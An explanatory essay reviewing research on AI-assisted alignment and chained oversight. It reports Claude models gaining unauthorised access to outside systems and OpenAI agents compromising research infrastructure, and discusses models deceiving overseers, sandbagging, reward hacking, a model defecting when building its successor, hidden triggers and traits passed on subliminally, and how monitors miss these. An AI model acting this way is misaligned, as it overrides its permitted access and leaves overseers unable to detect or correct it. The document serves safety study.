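The two kinds of task aren't cleanly separate, though. An agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task looks measurable because the agent either finds bad behaviour or doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues note that these small choices affect larger judgements, such as whether an experiment was valid.

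Even a well-defined search can fail without anybody noticing, as one did at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases, found three, and made them public on July 30. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

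Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company already knew about these four when it ran the scan, and a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The earlier mistake was discovered because an outside group needed the files.

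Some people expect reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks with checkable answers to produce models that are also good at tasks without them, as models already are at writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is fuzzy but easy to judge, so human feedback can explain the progress there. For tasks that are hard to judge, they discuss training on a related task with known answers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But it would learn what those tests measure, which helps only if they measure honesty. The alternative, for which they cite Carlsmith, is to understand how training carries over to new tasks well enough to predict the result without checking it, which nobody can do yet.

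Today's tests may not be good enough to support AI overseers training their own helper models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has become safer or has just learned to do well on the benchmark.

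Starting with measurable tasks also affects which research speeds up most. Suppose that 80% of an alignment team's time goes to measurable tasks, compared with 95% for a team that makes models more capable, and that agents do these tasks ten times as fast as people. The alignment team needs

0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%

of the time it needed before, so it works 3.6 times as fast. The other team needs 14.5%, and works 6.9 times as fast. Both benefit, but the alignment team falls behind, and it now spends 71% of its time on judgments that agents can't help with. The percentages are invented, and only the direction follows from the argument that alignment research contains more fuzzy work. Leike acknowledged a version of this problem in 2022. Empirical alignment research involves much the same daily work as other machine learning research, so a model that can do one can probably do the other, and it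 might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

### What automated researchers can do now

OpenAI used AI heavily for routine work, according to its figures from August 2026. Its research organisation ran 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

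These numbers measure activity, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole won't speed up by the same amount. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company is therefore at roughly the stage that Bowkis and colleagues call early automation, where agents do much of the work and people make the important judgments.

Usage figures can't show whether agents can come up with something new, which is the harder part of research. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing agents on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends. Comparing the agents' work with the known results would show how well they had done and whether their write-ups overstated it. A study of whether the next model is scheming has no known result to compare against, so the overseer might have to rely mostly on the write-up.

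### Outside reviews

If a company's models help to show that its models are safe, an outside reviewer can provide a check that doesn't come from those models. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and its conclusions show what such a check can and can't currently do.

In May, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR didn't think the company's February report adequately supported this claim.

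In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the argument about misaligned models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

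This matters a great deal for a plan that proceeds from one agent to the next. Evidence that Agent *N* is well aligned gives some reason for optimism about an agent trained in a similar way, but evidence that it is too weak to do serious damage does not, because Agent *N* + 1 is supposed to be stronger. Each model in a series could be correctly judged "low risk" while the main reason for that judgment gradually disappeared.

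The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next two publications, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company is supposed to take more care once a model crosses such a threshold, so disagreeing about whether that has happened means disagreeing about when the extra precautions should begin.

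According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had greater access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and described what was missing where it could, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

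### Waiting before the next model helps

A company could leave time to find mistakes by waiting before it lets a new model help build the next one.

The wait would come at a sensible point in the loop, after the company has assessed the new model but before that model's work affects its successor. How long it should last depends on how quickly people find mistakes. Anthropic discovered the gap in its search for hacking incidents within about a month of announcing the first three. But the fourth incident dated from January, about seven months earlier, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A three-month wait from that date would have ended in spring, before anyone discovered the incident. Outside testing might have revealed it sooner, since METR's involvement led Anthropic to the missing files.

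OpenAI's experience suggests how a company might behave if it had to wait before using its newest model. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. In August, it restricted work on its new Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on the Astra models fell by 59.2% the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A company that had to wait could likewise keep developing AI with its previous model, and could also use that model to check the new one.

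## How errors add up over successive levels of oversight

If a company uses each model to check the next, one missed problem can put an untrustworthy model in charge of checking its successors. Engels and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees a model that is stronger still. The series succeeds only if every step does, and their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimates how often that would happen.

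### Elo ratings for oversight

The estimate uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a 400-point lead gives 91%, and a 400-point deficit gives 9%.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For each oversight game, it also has one rating as the overseer and another as the subject trying to fool the overseer. A model can be better at spotting tricks than at playing them. Engels and colleagues expected both ratings to stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model can't play any better. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

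More than a dozen models then played four games against each other. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of nested oversight if the final subject's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's and each game used the number of steps that works best for it.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
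| Mafia | Work out, by discussion and voting, which of six players is secretly killing the others | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Say whether a program has a hidden fault that one particular input triggers | Overseers start ahead, but their opponents improve faster | 10.0% |
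| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a simulation | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. According to the team's summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it should level off near 50%.

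These estimates go beyond the data. The models' ratings span 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the results for a 400-point gap depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond that range. The models are also from early 2025 or before.

### How many steps to take

The company can choose how far apart to place the models in the series. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the final subject is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game favours overseers, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a subject of equal general ability. If the company covers the gap in *n* equal steps, each step succeeds with probability

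1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − 400)/400)),

and the whole chain succeeds with this probability raised to the power *n*.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 133 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The second step helps because each overseer faces a much easier opponent. But even with its advantage, an overseer has only a 91% chance of beating an opponent of equal general ability. Shrinking the gap between them can't raise a step's success rate above 91%, and each additional step is another chance to fail.

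More steps are worthwhile when the gap is wider. With an 800-point gap and the same advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and four steps 33%. But if the overseer had no advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps would reduce the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer's advantage is very large, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so a 1,500-point gap would take about nine steps. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, they estimate that the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one is best for larger gaps, where the subject's faster improvement has overtaken the overseer's initial lead.

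Training experiments give mixed evidence about small steps, and they mostly measure how well a strong model learns from a weak one, which is only part of oversight. Burns and colleagues tried a chain of models in chess. It helped the largest students most, but they concluded that simple chains won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that an intermediate model consistently reduced deception, perhaps because its knowledge covered cases that the weakest model's didn't. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), an intermediate model limited the strong model's loss of accuracy, but the weak teacher still harmed the strong model too much.

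Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* that passing mathematical skill through a chain of models worked slightly worse than passing it on in a single step. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to pass its skill on to models with up to 14 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 72.7% when it learned directly from the smallest model, and 70.0% to 71.3% at the end of a chain. All eight chains they tried did worse than the direct route.

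One intermediate model in these experiments scored 53.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 39.8% for the smallest model, but its student did worse than a student trained by the smallest model. A company therefore can't choose intermediate overseers by test scores alone.

### Failure over ten rounds

If all rounds have the same failure rate, the calculation is simpler. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of a failure that nobody detects. The chance of at least one such failure in ten rounds is

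1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If a separate check catches half of these failures, the rate per round falls to 2.5% and the total to

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%.

Engels and colleagues suggest expressing this kind of risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of no failures drops to 50%. With a 5% risk of failure per round, the half-life is between 13 and 14 rounds, and at 2.5% it is about 27.

For comparison, their summary cites a US standard under which a nuclear reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Keeping the total risk over ten rounds below 1 in 10,000 would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per round. Nobody could establish a rate that low by watching a few generations of models, so the evidence would have to come from tests within each round.

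### When failures have a common cause

These calculations treat the rounds as independent, but a flaw that one helper passes to the next can make many rounds fail together. The effect depends on whether the company needs every part of its system to work or only one.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, the figure is 10%. Successive rounds of oversight are different because all of them have to succeed:

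| Ten parts, each with a 10% failure rate | Failures are independent | All parts fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten checks on one model, only one of which has to work | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Ten successive rounds, all of which have to work | 65% | 10% |

If the failure rate per round is known and failures tend to occur together, assuming independence overstates the chain's risk. In the earlier example with a 5% rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten rounds could be as low as 5% instead of 40%. Such a failure would be hard to correct, though, because every overseer in the chain would have the same flaw.

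A more serious problem is that the rate itself may be wrong. Engels and colleagues estimated their ratings from games among models from several developers. In a company's chain, the overseer and the subject would usually come from the same developer, and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found more shared mistakes among more accurate models. If this trend continues, later rounds could fail more often than earlier ones, and a calculation with a fixed rate would be too optimistic.

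Shared flaws also weaken the separate check. The weaker of the two bug-finders described earlier catches 90% of the bugs the better one misses if their errors are unrelated, but only about half if the correlation is 0.3. The table shows the ten-round example with different catch rates.

| Share of failures the separate check catches | Failure rate per round | Chance of at least one failure in ten rounds |
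|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in the models' answers. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and found a correlation of 0.28 between the probes' errors.

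Choosing a checker from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. To reach the 5% in the last row, a company would probably need a different kind of check, such as running the code.

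### When a later round repairs an earlier one

In the chain model, any failure is final, which is too pessimistic if a later overseer can find and fix the problem. Suppose a sound model produces a flawed successor 5% of the time, and a flawed model produces a sound successor 20% of the time. After ten rounds, the chance that the current model is flawed is 19%, compared with 40% if repair never happens. If repair succeeds 50% of the time, the chance is 9%. At either repair rate, the chance levels off over further rounds instead of rising towards 100%.

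Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for outcome like this, which it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AI systems to take over alignment research wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned or wise, because their work would include improving their own alignment and judgment. They would still have to be non-scheming and good enough at aligning the next generation. The essay also recommends handing the work to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires. A model with a mistaken idea of what counts as aligned could make its successor worse while trying to improve it.

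A student can also lose some of its teacher's errors without anyone intending it. Li and Cai (2026) analysed this mathematically for simple linear models in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The student inherits the errors that fit the patterns it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The teachers' accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether errors shrink or grow in the next round.

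Li and Cai also prove that comparing the models' answers can't always show whether a student is better than its teacher. They construct two situations in which each model gives the same answers in both, but a student is better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels from outside. Language models are much more complicated, but this result suggests that a company shouldn't assume an error has disappeared just because the new model disagrees with the old one.

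Good training at a later stage may not repair the damage from an earlier one. Bao and colleagues first trained some students to imitate solutions written by the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then applied their usual method, in which students learn from their own attempts. Imitation lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 32 percentage points. The student never fully recovered, and its best score was 19.4 points lower than that of a student that skipped imitation.

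Some failures also can't be undone. If a model escapes in round 3, a better overseer in round 4 doesn't help. The chance of at least one such failure in ten rounds is still 40%, however good the repairs are.

Small errors can accumulate without any single round counting as a failure. For example, suppose a company accepts a new judge if it disagrees with the previous judge on no more than 3% of cases. If ten new judges in a row each disagree with the previous one on 2% of cases, all ten would pass, but the last could disagree with the original judge on as many as 20% of cases. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring models that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore measures change from the initial model instead of the previous one. But if the initial model was flawed, this measure would also count fixing the flaw as drift.

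### When the ratings change

The worked example gives the overseer a constant 400-point advantage. Training helper models is meant to increase that advantage, while a subject that learns to evade its overseer would reduce it. If better helpers added 200 points at every step, the best chain would succeed 83% of the time instead of 58%. If the subjects gained 200 points instead, it would succeed 25% of the time. In this example, improving the overseer affects the success rate much more than choosing between two, three or four steps.

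The estimate also assumes that oversight skill improves with general ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found little sign of this in nine models that checked whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type when the user had asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models were right only 60.9% of the time on average, and the more capable ones weren't clearly better. With nine models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

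Telling the models what to look for raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8% in a follow-up test. If these were win rates in an oversight game, the change would equal a gain of more than 200 Elo points, with no increase in general ability. A chain might therefore do better than Engels and colleagues estimate if each overseer has good instructions, but more capable overseers alone might not improve it much.

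For some questions, no overseer can succeed with the information it has. Xu shows that when an overseer judges a single transcript, and harmful and harmless cases are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed

½ + ½ TV,

where TV measures how different the harmful and harmless transcripts look, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Sandbagging is hard to detect for this reason, because a deliberately poor answer can look exactly like an honest failure. Adding more capable overseers to the chain wouldn't help. In Xu's data-leak test, models stayed at chance when they had to imagine what the assistant would have done under other conditions. They reached 90.0% when they could compare an actual second run and had a rule for doing so.

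Changing the method of oversight can also change how quickly oversight gets harder. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested judges and agents of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents grew. When the judge only extracted individual facts and a logic program worked out what followed from them, accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent. This is better than the ratings for ordinary judges would predict, but the method works only where someone can express the relevant rule in formal logic.

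Oversight can also inflate the next overseer's rating. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes a theory of how much work to delegate, which it says Engels and colleagues' work lacks. It also warns that oversight may mask an agent's real competence. For instance, if a critic fixes a model's mistakes before anyone counts them, the model may seem ready to oversee its successor even though it still depends on the critic.

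### Games and real oversight

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified. They simulated only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They also told models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might be considerably better at it, so the success rates could be too high.

They could be too low in other respects. A real overseer may get many chances to notice that a model is untrustworthy. Even if it detects only 10% of attempted backdoors, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. This helps if the model has to succeed repeatedly to do serious harm, but not if the first undetected backdoor is enough.

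In the chain model, winning a game also counts as making the subject trustworthy. Finding a backdoor shows that the model that wrote it shouldn't oversee anything yet. The company would still have to retrain that model and establish that it had improved, and the ratings don't cover this work. There is also little practical experience to draw on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer comes close, but it helps programmers find mistakes and doesn't decide whether a model can be trusted to oversee the next one.

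A model could also behave well in every earlier round and still fail at the step that matters most. In the essay on handing work over to AI mentioned earlier, Clymer imagines a model that plans to do its ordinary tasks safely and defect only when it is responsible for creating its successor. Its success rate on ordinary tasks would then be weak evidence of how it would behave at that step. Clymer thinks such a plan might be detectable in the model's thoughts, and also suggests having a varied group of AI systems look for faults in one another. Both would add checks within a round, so their value depends on whether the systems share blind spots.

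## Traits that pass from teacher to student

Unlike wrong labels, which a company can find by checking them, some traits pass from one model to another through data in which a reviewer would find nothing wrong. Some models have also become harmful after training on their own harmless answers. Both effects could occur in a helper trained on an earlier helper's outputs, though nearly all the experiments so far used general-purpose chat models.

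### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. The standard experiment runs as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
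4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask this student to name its favourite animal.

A student often names its teacher's favorite animal, but the rate depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. When they adjusted all of a student's weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When they trained only a *rank-1 adapter*, a small add-on that greatly restricts how training can change the model, the student named the cat 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both methods passed on the preference strongly.

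A company might therefore train a small trial model on an old helper's outputs, see no effect, and then see a strong effect when it trains the real helper with a different method or more data.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this transfer. Instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student copy of the model trained to reproduce those numbers develops a similar shift, which affects its answers about animals. When the researchers reversed the shift in trained students, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

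This would explain why the trait passes mainly between models with the same starting weights, since other models represent the same idea with a different direction. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different starting models, so using an unrelated model reduces the risk without removing it.

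Ordinary text can carry a trait in a second way. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. A student trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference, even if it is built on a different model. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that found subtle hints of the preference in those remaining answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. A critic's reports are also ordinary text, so a new critic trained on them might pick up a trait from their meaning as well as from patterns specific to the model.

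### More than a favourite animal

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to the ones an overseer would worry about than a simple, harmless love of owls. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a similar experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers didn't improve.

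Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on number sequences from the teacher, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss this behavior. A third teacher cheated at chess against an engine it couldn't beat fairly. After training on its number sequences, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

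These results are evidence that fairly complex traits can pass from teacher to student, but they don't show how often this happens in normal development. All the students fell short of their teachers, and the amount of transfer varied with the set-up. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text, whereas the letter-counting student needed only the text. The letter-counting student also scored higher than the 48.8% that Dubiński and colleagues reached by adding a single direction to the original model's activations, so Blank and colleagues' explanation may not cover every trait.

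Testing a new helper only for its predecessor's known faults may miss related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own. For instance, if a bug-finding helper is too lenient towards one programming style, its successor might become lenient towards a similar style that nobody tests. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are.

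### Traits in a judge's verdicts

A helper may learn from an earlier judge's verdicts without reading anything the judge wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verdict alone can carry a trait. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge told to love one animal then picked a winner and a loser, and the student trained on these pairs.

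The judge's score for a sequence *c* was

log P(*c* | loves cats) − log P(*c* | neutral),

so the winner was the sequence that the instruction made most likely relative to the neutral judge. Training on the pairs increased the student's preference for the judge's animal, and swapping winners and losers reduced it. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. In some cases a second round of judging and training made it stronger.

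The subtraction makes the bias unusually easy to learn because it removes everything that the biased and neutral judges have in common. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept that common part. Their students wrote lists of invented words or numbers and earned a reward based on the probability the judge assigned to each list. To isolate the judge's preference, the researchers compared pairs of runs that differed only in which animal the judge preferred.

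The researchers detected transfer in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The shifts were small. A shift near the middle of the range changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, which hardly affects the answers a user sees. When the judge came from a different model family, the researchers detected no transfer. In further experiments with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, those preferences did show up in the students' answers.

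A new bug-finder that trains on its predecessor's verdicts is in a similar position, especially if both start from the same model. But the main experiments in both papers used the judge's internal probabilities, whereas many judges only write "accept" or "reject". Magistrali and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of written verdicts. Nobody has established whether a habit such as overlooking one kind of bug can pass from teacher to student through verdicts on unrelated code.

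### Over several generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports the experiment most like a chain of helpers. The first model trained on text about owls and then wrote 30,000 number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model trained only on those numbers and wrote new ones for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. The researchers tracked how often each generation named the owl and whether its activations still showed a trace of the preference. The paper's title describes the outcome and suggests that a trace can outlast the behaviour. If so, a helper that passes a behavioural test could still hand the trait on.

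Inherited traits don't necessarily grow with repeated fine-tuning. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested a range of traits in models with up to 70 billion parameters and usually found little or no amplification. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect. The second-round increase that Magistrali and colleagues saw may be specific to how they chose pairs.

*Model collapse* is a different effect, in which models that repeatedly train on their own outputs lose quality and variety. A bug-finding model, for example, might report fewer and fewer kinds of bug. Gong and colleagues point out that this is a loss of ability and not necessarily a safety failure. A helper could also inherit a dangerous trait without its reports becoming less varied.

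### Progressive misalignment

In subliminal learning, the teacher has the trait from the start. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes a case in which the first teacher behaves safely and harmful behaviour develops during training.

In *self-distillation*, which Jin and colleagues used with critiques, one model acts as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees something extra in its prompt, such as an instruction or a user's feedback. Developers use the method to make the benefit of a good hint permanent. In the version with the strongest effects, the steps are:

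1. The model receives a request together with a short cue, such as the word "Excellent", and writes an answer.
2. The same model, without the cue, trains to match the word-by-word probabilities that it had with the cue.
3. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next request.

If *x* is the request, *f* the cue and *y* the answer, step 2 reduces the sum over all positions *t* of

KL(π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁)),

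where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The sum is zero when the cue no longer makes a difference. In the *on-policy* version, the model answers without the cue, and the cue then arrives as feedback on that answer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two open-weight models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Phi-4, using only 20 harmful requests that the models had at first refused or answered safely. They measured how often the trained models complied with harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, which doesn't include those 20. The table shows results for the version in the numbered steps, with the cue "Excellent".

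| Training requests | Qwen3 complies | Phi-4 complies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Specially selected harmless ones | 83% | 70% |

The cue "I like Owls" had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. The on-policy version generally had a weaker effect, with compliance of 47% to 57% for "Excellent". The control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

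In another experiment, comments from a simulated user replaced the fixed cue. Another Qwen model played the user, who was either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person and was told to accept refusals and encourage the assistant. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the on-policy version, the user had to be positive about any answer, so nothing in the feedback discouraged the assistant once it began to comply with harmful requests.

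Among six sizes of Qwen3, larger models changed more. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, which gives the student more to copy.

All these figures describe the models near their most harmful. For each set-up, the researchers chose the stage of training with the highest combined score on two harmfulness tests, after excluding models whose answers had broken down into repetition or nonsense. For Qwen3 with "Excellent", that stage came after six passes through the 20 requests. A developer who stopped training earlier might see a smaller effect.

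### Why the teacher has to keep changing

The harmful rise in compliance appeared only when each updated model became the next teacher. Ordinary training on the first teacher's 20 safe answers didn't cause it, and neither did self-distillation with the teacher frozen in its original state.

Some made-up numbers show why this could matter. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and a cue multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.05. A student that perfectly copies the original teacher complies 1.05% of the time, however long it trains. But if each student becomes the next teacher and the cue keeps the same effect, 100 rounds multiply the odds by

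1.05¹⁰⁰ = 131,

and the model then complies 57% of the time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the harmless cues to the original models' prompts lowered compliance or left it unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. The trained models differed from the originals mainly in those words. This is still a hypothesis, and the researchers don't know which properties of a cue cause the problem.

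It is also unclear how easily the effect could arise by accident. In early tests, randomly generated harmless requests didn't cause it on their own. To find harmless requests that did, the researchers used answers from a model that had already become harmful and selected requests whose updates would push the current model towards such answers, which a developer wouldn't normally do.

The selection method couldn't reliably identify safe requests. Training on the 20 harmless requests it ranked least risky made Qwen3 somewhat safer but raised Phi-4's compliance from 26% to as much as 55%.

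These experiments tested whether general assistants refused harmful requests. Nobody has tested whether this kind of training also makes a critic or verifier worse at its job. The closest equivalent would be a safety judge that grades with detailed instructions, learns to grade the same way without them, and then teaches its successor. Such a judge would regularly read harmful requests, so its training data might resemble the 20 in the experiment more than an ordinary assistant's would.

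A developer could miss the change when approving a new helper, because the trained models did as well as before on tests of school mathematics and instruction following, even though they now complied with most harmful requests. The frozen-teacher result suggests keeping the same teacher over many updates and testing its replacement before using it to teach. The experiments don't show how many updates would be safe.

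### When consistency preserves a fault

Many training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself, for instance by having it choose its most confident answer or improve its own draft. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They took 108 models they had trained to misbehave, then trained each one either on its own outputs or to respond consistently to related prompts.

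| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani think that consistency training weakens inconsistent faults and strengthens consistent ones. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, while the sycophantic ones nearly always agreed and praised in the same way.

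They also prove when selecting the highest-scoring answer makes a model worse. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is bad. If η rises with *s*, selection increases the share of bad answers, and having more candidates increases it further. For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score highest. Choosing the best of four then gives a sycophantic answer

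1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

of the time.

In most of the experiments, though, scores had little to do with whether an answer was bad. Reward hacking fell about as much when the models trained on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection, which suggests that training on self-generated text caused most of the reduction. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points with this training but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts, so the revision step probably made it worse.

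When a separate reward model chose the answers, reward hacking again decreased, but sycophancy still increased. Earlier training on human feedback did much more to limit sycophancy, which rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without such training and hardly changed in the versions that had it.

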